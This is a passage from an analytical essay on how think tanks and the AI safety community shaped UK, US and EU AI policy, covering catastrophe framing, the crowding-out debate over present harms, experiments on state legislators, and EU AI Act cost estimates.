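The two definitions share the word "frontier" and a similar outlook, but Anderljung and colleagues identified frontier models by how dangerous they could be, while the Bletchley governments compared them with the best existing models. The governments' approach is close to the rough test that the July paper had offered as a starting point, so some borrowing is likely, though not necessarily from a think tank. Blair and Hague had written about "frontier models" a month before the paper appeared, and company staff who helped write it could have brought the word to officials themselves.

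Officials also moved away from the most dramatic version of the idea, and the declaration contains neither "extinction" nor "existential". In a companion paper with five scenarios for 2030, the UK Government wrote that frontier models could be risky without being AGI. Governments that disagreed about superintelligence could still endorse a concern about hackers and pathogens, much as their security officials could have in 2018.

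### How the idea travelled

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University studied the community behind these texts. They called it the AI safety epistemic community, meaning that its members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, take career advice from the same circle, and end up at an AI company, a university or a policy group. In their view, the spread of members across those places ensures the community a continuing voice in debates about AI.

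The documents of 2018 to 2023 fit this account well. Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Anderljung wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, and two years later they were three of the six lead authors of the frontier paper. Brundage and Avin, the first two authors in 2018, also worked on that paper, and its acknowledgements list six more of the 2018 authors. Leung was on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2021 while working for OpenAI. An official who read all three reports might have taken them for separate sources, although they came largely from one group.

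Forecasts reached government documents in the same way as the Oxford figure on jobs had. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the next hundred years at one in six. This is one philosopher's judgement, yet it appears in *Future Proof*, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience later compared the odds to Russian roulette. *Future Proof* also told ministers that the median forecast in a survey of scientists was human-level AI by 2040.

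Prize competitions and papers had a slower influence. Prizes drew newcomers to questions the community cared about, and papers gave officials something to cite. Many of the organisations involved also relied on the same few funders, mainly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

Critics think that such a tight circle is bad at catching its own mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who live, work and socialise in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a forum that admits members mainly on the trust of existing ones. It cites researchers who see a parallel with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses.)

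Members of the community respond that universities mostly turned the subject away. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until recently academics thought it "very fringe". Community members also say that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. They post their work online, where anyone can read it for free and criticize it, and they argue that a field with so few specialists was bound to be close-knit.

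These explain well how the community became closed, and the openness of its papers is a point in its favor. But they don't address the most important problem for governments, which is that officials without technical staff could not easily tell agreement among independent experts from agreement among friends. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings were influential partly because both had built their reputations outside the community.

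Oldenburg and Papyshev worry instead that competing accounts of AI each narrow the choices governments consider. They base this argument on three texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction and wants AI development halted or put under strict international control; one from an investor who wants to speed AI up; and one from critics of its present harms. One text per camp is thin evidence, and the British record only partly fits the argument. Ministers accepted much of the warning about extinction but chose voluntary testing, one of the mildest policies available.

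### ChatGPT, the scientists, the companies and the tests

ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation. In November 2023 ministers called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and Blair and Hague wrote that official advisers had missed language models until ChatGPT was headline news. Even the Centre for Long-Term Resilience attributes the government's progress to Covid-19 and "extraordinary AI progress such as ChatGPT". ChatGPT came out too late to explain the wording of 2021, but it almost certainly explains the money and the summit, since two years of official concern about AGI had produced nothing on that scale.

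A chatbot that writes essays doesn't obviously suggest a risk of bioweapons or of machines that escape control. Ministers could as easily have responded to it by focusing on schools, copyright or office jobs. But they were what Fagan calls "agenda takers", and other people already had a finished account of the problem to offer them. The think tanks' best claim to influence is that they helped set the direction of the response.

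Leading scientists and company heads could also have steered governments toward catastrophic risk, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the think tanks. Bengio and Hinton had authority of their own, but they used it by signing a one-sentence statement that a non-profit had published and collected signatures for. The UK then asked Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI risk. Dario Amodei, who met Sunak as head of Anthropic, had co-written the 2018 report while at OpenAI.

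Transformer suggests that the companies have a less flattering motive for warning of catastrophe, which is to present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. Sunak's meeting gave them an excellent chance to do so. Still, Amodei's name on the 2018 report shows that at least one of the three was worried about dangerous uses of AI long before his company sold a chatbot.

In 2023, governments based their concern about catastrophic risk mostly on forecasts rather than measured capabilities, as they had with AI's effect on jobs. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that July that the models then on release did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to pose such a risk.

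In 2026 the UK government's own research body, now called the AI Security Institute, published work on how fast AI was getting better at hacking without human help.

Work like this came far too late to explain why the 2021 and 2023 documents mention catastrophic risk. But it lets officials examine the concern about cyberattacks, which recurs from the 2018 report to Bletchley, without relying on any think tank.

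### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suggests a focus on hostile states and criminals more than on AI escaping human control, but the minister's statement to Parliament on 24 February was broader. The minister cited Bengio's report for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said the country could not ignore these risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

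In the same year, the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer reports that the center's head of safety is Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit central to the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied. In both countries, the institute's name changed more than its staff or subject did.

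Britain's AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. In 2023 ministers gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It now describes its job as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of catastrophe or humanity. But it still studies whether people can control AI, and in May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

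## Did attention to catastrophe push aside jobs and present harms?

In 2023 many researchers who study the present harms of AI argued that warnings of extinction were pushing other concerns aside by using up the little time that officials had for AI. Counts of bills, official documents and speeches since then mostly suggest that this did not happen, although the best experiment on the question tested the public, not officials.

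### The case that one crowds out the other

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary*). Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms from AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies using the systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege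 that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The critics' argument depends on legislators having little time. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress looks at a technology once and then moves on, and asked, "if you only have one shot, what do you do?" If legislators spend that chance on systems that might escape control, they may not return to the systems that already decide who gets a loan.

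Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would produce policies "fundamentally inappropriate" for bias, misinformation or privacy. Her example was licensing for companies that build advanced models, which she thought would protect the biggest companies. Licensing would also do little for someone a biased system had already turned down for a job.

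The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies AI's effects on society, asked governments directly to address present harms. It and other guests at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 signed a statement, published as *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. The signatories pointed to software that affects workers' pay, automated decisions about benefits, and biometric checks in migration and schools. They asked governments to begin by enforcing existing laws, and argued that a society without the institutions to handle these problems would be badly prepared for later ones.

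The argument also came from within the industry. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a late 2023 post on a forum for effective altruists, collects quotations from that summer and autumn. In one, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complains that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of extinction simply served the big companies, since at least one of them would have preferred less of it.

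### The reply

Brauner and Chan, who had both volunteered on the extinction statement of May 2023, defended attention to catastrophe in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They argued that present harms and future catastrophes have some of the same causes. One is that developers don't know how to make a system do exactly what they intend. For example, a health system's algorithm was meant to give care to the patients who needed it most, but it used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is competition, which pushes organisations to use AI before anyone has checked it properly. Brauner and Chan said outside audits and stronger public oversight would help with both present harms and future catastrophes.

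Bristow and colleagues also found that the two groups support many of the same policies but disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and about how much money and attention for one concern must reduce what the other receives.

The forum post explains why that second disagreement is hard to settle by argument. Officials have limited attention, but a new worry about AI could take time from a subject unrelated to AI, and it could also make people more interested in AI's other dangers. Even a rise in attention to bias during 2023 would not refute the critics, because ChatGPT increased attention to almost everything about AI, and attention to bias might have risen further without the warnings of extinction.

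The post's tests found little sign of crowding out. Its author used Google searches from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other topics. Greater interest in extinction went with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Funding had not disappeared either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The author works in AI governance, admits to being closer to the extinction camp, and calls each piece of evidence weak. The search estimates also assume that no hidden factor drove interest in several topics at once, which is hard to believe for 2023.

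### An experiment on the public

The most careful test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that writing style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would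 matter.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction and raised their rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first study it rose slightly. Across the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

One result gave the critics some support. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put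 the finding a little more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiment tests a narrower question than the one the critics raised. Committees have to decide which hearing to hold first, a choice that survey respondents do not face because they can give every danger a high score. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

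### What officials wrote

The agenda certainly grew. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). State legislators introduced another 191 in 2023 and enacted 14. These totals don't show the bills' subjects, but the forum post lists bipartisan bills in Congress from the second half of 2023 on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so hearings are probably a better guide to how legislators used their limited time. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on "Oversight of AI" held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. One was about journalism and one about election deepfakes. The other four had general titles, such as "Principles for Regulation", and none was specifically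 about jobs.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count by topic. It covers 684 federal documents dated between January 2020 and January 2026, from an archive that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains. The paper uses a language model's coding of whether each document mentioned each of 24 risks and whether it described clear measures against that risk.

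| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with clear measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Present harms clearly still received attention. Privacy and fraud rank above everything associated with catastrophe, and federal officials wrote about mass harm only somewhat more often than about discrimination. The catastrophic risks that officials took up mostly involved weapons and hacking. AI with its own goals, the idea central to the extinction debate, appears about as rarely as damage to jobs.

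The count includes proposals that never became law and leaves out general employment and civil rights laws, which may matter more to workers than anything written about AI. It also isn't split by year, so it can't show whether discrimination received a smaller share of attention after 2023. The low figure for jobs is easier to interpret, because Schiff's study showed that federal officials were already neglecting displaced workers before catastrophe featured much in their documents.

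State officials paid even less attention to the extinction debate. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44 percent of the reports by state AI committees discussed misinformation and 27 percent discussed excessive reliance on AI, but none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. The reports were evidently a poor guide to legislation, since California and New York both enacted laws in late 2025 requiring large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes.

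### The return of jobs

Outside the United States, the best evidence comes from parliamentary debates. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify speeches about AI and work, and checked the model against speeches that people had coded. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches on AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about two in every thousand to almost six.

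The data start in 2023, when the extinction debate was already under way, so that year's 18 percent may have been unusually low and the later rise may be a recovery. The study also did not count speeches about catastrophe. But it does rule out the possibility that jobs were lastingly pushed out of parliamentary debate.

Job loss and insecure incomes made up 53 percent of what members said when they described AI as a threat to work. This is the old labour-displacement frame, but members did not revive all of the old remedies. More than half of the responses they proposed were about investing in AI and helping firms and governments adopt it. Regulation and training each made up about a fifth, and income support and similar help for people who lose out made up only 2.3 percent. Parties disagreed mainly over whether AI was a danger to workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took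 a clear view called it a danger, while parties of the right, including the radical right, mostly described it as an opportunity.

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The estimate came from the minority staff of the Senate committee responsible for labour, not from a university or think tank. A few months later Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres.

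People worried about AI's larger dangers have also begun to talk about work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. Drawing on earlier evidence and a test of messages on 1,063 people, they reported that concern grows when the subject is employment, relationships or mental health. If campaigners worried about catastrophe act on these findings, they will draw more attention to jobs.

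Even so, it is unclear how much a politician gains by campaigning on AI and jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most knew little about AI and automation, but pessimism about their effect on work was widespread and many wanted the government to act. The researchers then showed participants competing political accounts of AI's economic effects and invited them to sign real petitions on Change.org. The accounts moved people's policy views in the expected directions but made them less likely to take part, and support for the most extreme petitions fell.

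Signing a petition is a small act, and an experiment can't reproduce a long campaign or a wave of layoffs. Still, the result suggests a reason for politicians' caution about AI and jobs that is unrelated to extinction. They may have seen that voters were worried but doubted that taking a side would get those voters to turn out.

### Replacement or addition?

Most governments added catastrophe to a list of concerns that already included privacy, bias and work. "From jobs to catastrophe" describes the order in which the best-known warnings appeared, but it is misleading as a description of what governments worried about. Biden's executive order came five months after the extinction statement and covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as new rules for powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that same month that hypothetical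 dangers were diverting legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of displacement, because it had a limited number of sessions. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers had said beforehand that they were not playing down bias or job losses, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. That division of work was defensible, but it depended on others addressing those harms. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had spent years pressing ministers on extreme risks, joined AI Now in signing a statement that asked governments to do so.

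## Do legislators respond to what think tanks send them?

In an experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email every state legislator in the United States about AI. Offices took more interest when the email contained a story or a set of facts. It is much less clear how many more offices responded, or whether any of them went on to act differently.

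### The email experiment

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff worked with what they describe as a leading non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar that December on AI for state legislators. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. The versions combined three kinds of content with two frames.

Some offices received a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition system. Others received expert information, meaning neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet attached. Both the stories and the expert information were framed around either technological competition, with its economic and geopolitical consequences, or the ethical and social effects of AI. The control group's email only described the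 think tank and linked to its website.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that engagement was 28 percent higher than in the control group for expert information and 34 percent higher for stories. The researchers were surprised that the two did about equally well, because governments put so much effort into getting technical expertise on AI, through task forces, fellowships and staff exchanges.

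The frames did equally well too. Legislators were as interested in ethical harms as in economic competition, and this was true in both parties.

Offices engaged more in states with well-resourced legislatures, where members have more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The higher engagement in states without AI laws suggests that a think tank has its best chance early, before a legislature has settled views and regular advisers. But think tanks may struggle to make up for missing expertise, since the legislatures that most need outside help were the least likely to open the message.

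### How large is a rise of 30 percent?

The paper's abstract and the researchers' own article about the study give only the relative rises in engagement, so a reader of either can't tell how many more offices engaged. If the researchers split the offices evenly, about 2,400 received each kind of content. Two invented starting figures show how much the absolute change could vary. If 2 in every 100 offices engaged with the control email, a 30 percent rise would mean that roughly 15 more offices engaged with a story. If 20 in every 100 engaged with the control email, the same rise would mean almost 150 more.

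The number of clicks may have been small, judging by a follow-up survey. In December 2021 the researchers asked 7,355 state legislators to fill it in, and 129 offices did, or about 2 percent. Clicking a link takes less effort than filling in a survey, so the click rate was probably higher.

Engaging even 15 offices could be worthwhile, since emails cost almost nothing to send and one of the 15 might belong to the chair of a relevant committee. But if a think tank told its donors only that legislators' engagement rose 30 percent, the figure would be true but would give them very little idea of how many offices were involved.

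The control group also limits what the experiment can show about think tanks. Every office, including those in the control group, received an email from the same organisation. The results therefore show how much a story or fact sheet adds to a think tank's email, but not how much difference hearing from a think tank makes, or whether legislators would have responded as well to a company or a university. Offices may also simply find a link to a story about a wrongful arrest more tempting than a link to an organisation's home page.

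### Clicks, positions and votes

A click means that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, was curious. In the terms used earlier, that is a small amount of access, well short of influence. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) came closer to measuring influence, though on other subjects. It reported a field experiment that gave randomly chosen state legislators policy research on pending bills to see whether a briefing changed their positions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Zelizer described working for a caucus in a Southern legislature, meeting about 75 members and preparing briefings on 16 bills.

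The Niskanen Center calls this line of research an optimistic account of lawmakers, in which most members take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their minds when those colleagues do. If so, a think tank might need to persuade only a few people. But Zelizer approached members on behalf of their own caucus, and they may pay less attention to a stranger's email.

A message that attracts attention can also be less persuasive. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) tested messages about public spending on childcare and found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for it. Schiff and Schiff did not measure support, so some of their stories may have attracted readers without persuading them. Experiments are rare in this area. Scott and colleagues (2023), who tested emails that put researchers in touch with state legislators, note that very little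 earlier work had tested such outreach experimentally.

None of the six emails warned of catastrophe, and the competition frame was more about rivalry and economic strength than lost jobs, so the experiment did not compare the labour-displacement frame with a catastrophic one. It shows that legislators will read about more than one version of the AI problem, but whether they would have been as interested in engineered pathogens or uncontrollable machines is an open question.

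The experiment is also dated, because it took place a year before ChatGPT's release. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* gives some idea of how much changed, with surveys of about 500 county, town and city officials in the spring of 2022 and about 500 a year later. Over that year, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. In 2022 the officials were almost evenly split on whether AI's effects up to 2100 would be good or bad. In 2023, 55 percent expected them to be bad and 22 percent good.

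In 2023, an email about AI would have reached legislators who were more worried but also busier, with many more people writing to them. There was still demand for information, and across the two surveys, 52 percent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

### Does the public lead Congress?

Think tanks compete for legislators' attention with voters, journalists and other politicians. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied part of that competition in Congress. The data, from January 2017 to December 2019, were 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, all tweets about AI by members of Congress, and New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff used keyword lists to find messages about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then counted each group's messages by week.

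In one set of models, when public tweets about AI were one standard deviation higher in a given week, members of Congress sent 22.4 percent more tweets about AI that week. The absolute increase was small, at 1.49 extra tweets on a base of 6.66 for the whole of Congress. The effect of Congress on the public was only about 2 percent. A second set of models measured whether one group's tweets predicted another's in the following two weeks, which is better evidence of who moved first. The results were similar, with public attention explaining 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention.

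The public seemed to lead Congress only on AI in general and on innovation. The estimated effect for ethics was smaller and could have been chance, and for competition there was almost none. Yet ethics grew fastest in Congress, from almost none of members' AI tweets in 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. Among the public, it rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

Someone other than the public on Twitter probably got Congress interested in the ethics of AI. Think tanks are plausible candidates, along with academics, campaign groups, journalists and members of Congress who copied each other. That would fit Schiff's earlier conclusion that experts drove most of the agenda, but the time series supports this only indirectly, by suggesting that the public's tweets were not the cause. Its models don't include experts or think tanks.

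Leaving think tanks out of the analysis could also distort the result for the public. If citizens and members of Congress shared the same think tank report, both groups would tweet more at the same time, and part of the think tank's effect would look like the public's. Schiff warns that an outside event could produce the same pattern. People who use the hashtag are also unlikely to be typical voters. The data predate the time when catastrophic risk became a common subject in Washington.

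*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes a study in which state legislators followed the lead of both their constituents and national politicians, and responded most to politically engaged partisans at home. A think tank that wants a state bill may do better to interest a US senator or the state's party activists than to write to legislators directly.

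### Whom legislators say they listen to

The 129 offices that answered the follow-up survey came from 44 states. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked them to rank seven kinds of adviser on AI policy by how important it was to listen to each. On AI policy in general, "academic researchers and think tanks" ranked second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

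The survey offered think tanks and academics as a single choice, so this apparently favorable result for think tanks may reflect what legislators think of professors at their state university. Jacobson and colleagues mostly discuss the answers as being about academics. The distinction matters because academics usually have less of a stake in a particular bill.

The offices that replied were probably more interested in AI than most. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody replied from California or Texas. Among respondents, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between the two views, 73 percent said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest thought them fairly easy to deal with.

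The survey, which had a small sample of state legislators, covered jobs but not extinction or loss of control. Only 30 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of automating work outweighed the benefits. Among Democrats, that share was much higher for police use of AI (51 percent) and autonomous weapons (65 percent), compared with 18 and 29 percent of Republicans. Years after the 47 percent estimate became famous, these legislators were not especially alarmed about automation.

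### How AI bills became partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also traced how state legislatures passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022, using hearings, floor debates and votes. Their four case studies cover five measures, because Illinois revisited its law two years later.

| State and year | Use of AI | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Predicting which defendants are risky to release before trial | Public access to how the tool works | Unanimous |
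| Illinois, 2019 | Reviewing videos of job interviews | Tell applicants and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Choosing whom to interview in person | Report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Setting insurance prices | Test for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition by police and schools | Pause new purchases and write rules | Republicans divided |

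The parties tended to agree when a bill was about secrecy or consent and to split when it was about race. The clearest example is Idaho, where the original bill would have required proof that the tools were free from bias. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys called bias in algorithms a "theoretical potential problem" and said that unfairness in the existing bail system was a real one. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued instead that defendants should be able to see inside a "black box". With the bias requirement removed, the bill passed both chambers unanimously.

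Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A new issue such as AI doesn't yet belong to any one area of policy, so its supporters can attach it to an area where the parties get along rather than one where they fight. In Colorado in 2022, a bill that dealt with schools as well as police avoided the usual quarrel over policing. The same choices can produce a consensus that doesn't last. Republicans may have accepted a weak disclosure rule to prevent a stronger one, while Democrats may have accepted it as a first step. Jacobson and colleagues think agreement became less likely after 2022, as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, lobbying became better organised, and legislators turned to stricter rules.

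Votes on many more bills support the same conclusion. Chinnu Parinandi, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, described matching 181 state AI bills with individual legislators' votes. Jacobson and colleagues took that research as a sign that party and ideology were increasingly shaping AI policy. Parinandi considers the study already dated because it ends in 2022.

This is useful to think tanks because much of their work is choosing how to frame issues. If the analysis is right, a frame can gain support from both parties when it presents AI as a new problem and lose that support when it presents AI as worsening an old, partisan one. Warnings about losing control of AI might therefore have begun with an advantage over warnings about discrimination, since neither party had a traditional position on loss of control. None of the four cases tests this extrapolation.

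Think tanks rarely appear in these accounts. In Idaho the most important outside group was the American Bail Coalition, a trade association for companies that insure bail. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the new tools made easier. The coalition's director helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it, the kind of work Heritage pioneered in Washington. In Colorado, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among the witnesses who opposed the insurance pricing bill or wanted large changes to it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics spoke. At the hearings on the facial recognition bill a year later, all six academic witnesses supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

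Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped to win Republican votes. They may have, but the facial recognition bill also faced much weaker opposition. The insurers had lobbied for decades, while one of the bill's two opponents was Clearview AI, a company founded in 2017. All four cases are laws that passed, so they can't show whether a think tank ever helped to stop a bill.

### What state committees heard and wrote

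Since 2023 many states have set up committees to study AI before writing laws, which gives think tanks another way to reach legislators. *Regulating AI* found such committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published a report. Seventeen of the 18 date from 2023 or 2024 and so, unlike the email experiment, came after ChatGPT's release.

According to New Jersey's report, 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed the state's committee came from industry, including Microsoft and several startups, 11 from academia, and only three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee also heard from Microsoft and Google. Across the states, industry, government and academia seem to have had the largest roles. The analysis does not count think tanks separately, and some of the academics may have worked at university-based think tanks.

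The committees wrote more about what AI could do for their states than about its dangers. Eleven of the 18 gave economic growth as one of their reasons for studying it. Eight mentioned inequality or worse jobs as dangers, while only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. No committee discussed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, which appears in 48 percent of the research literature used for comparison.

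In the federal documents that Hung and colleagues counted, mass harm came up about three times as often as damage to jobs, the reverse of the order in the states. States may leave weapons and hackers to the federal government, and workers' problems are closer to their usual business. Think tanks that warn of catastrophe may also have focused more on national governments. A committee that hears mainly from companies and state agencies is likely to write about the concerns they raise.

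Many of the recommendations were vague. Georgia's committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law without saying which laws. In 2020, Vermont's advised against new regulations for the time being. Others asked for more data or discussion, and Connecticut's proposed a permanent advisory committee with members from industry, universities and government, but no seat reserved for think tanks.

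## How did think tanks shape the EU AI Act?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. One think tank produced a cost estimate for the Commission, another gave the law's opponents a much higher one, and others drafted rules for the models behind chatbots. The cost dispute drew headlines but had no visible effect on the law. There is better evidence that think tanks influenced the rules on general-purpose AI, the Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks. The Future of Life Institute was calling for such rules before ChatGPT was released. National governments cut the rules back before the law passed, partly at the urging of AI companies.

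The Commission drafts EU laws but can't pass them. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected Parliament each write their own version, and the three institutions then settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. A different country chairs the Council every six months and writes its compromise texts. Anyone with a proposal therefore had to persuade several sets of officials, and opponents had several chances to undo the result.

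The Commission's draft regulated uses of AI more than the technology itself. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and placed few requirements on most other AI.

### What would the Act cost?

The Commission hired the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to study the likely effects of regulating AI. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) divided the draft's requirements for high-risk AI into five groups: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. They estimated how many hours of work each group would require and what that work would cost. DataGuidance's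 *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported that the total was 17 percent of the cost of investing in AI.

The 17 percent applied only to high-risk AI systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed would make up 10 percent of all AI systems. They also allowed for business as usual, the work a careful company would do without a law, such as checking that its product is accurate.

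In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a much larger estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, by its analyst Benjamin Mueller, estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank that had played down the alarm about jobs.

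CEPS replied in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. Its researchers thought Mueller had probably multiplied 17 percent by an upper estimate of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025, as if every AI system were high-risk. A Commission official gave Tech Monitor the same explanation. If they are right, he started from an investment figure of about €182 billion (€31 billion divided by 0.17).

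| Calculation | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment | €31 billion |
| 17% of the 35% that Mueller thought the Act might reach | about €11 billion |
| 17% of the 10% that CEPS assumed to be high-risk | about €3.1 billion |
| CEPS's estimate after allowing for business as usual | about €2.4 billion |
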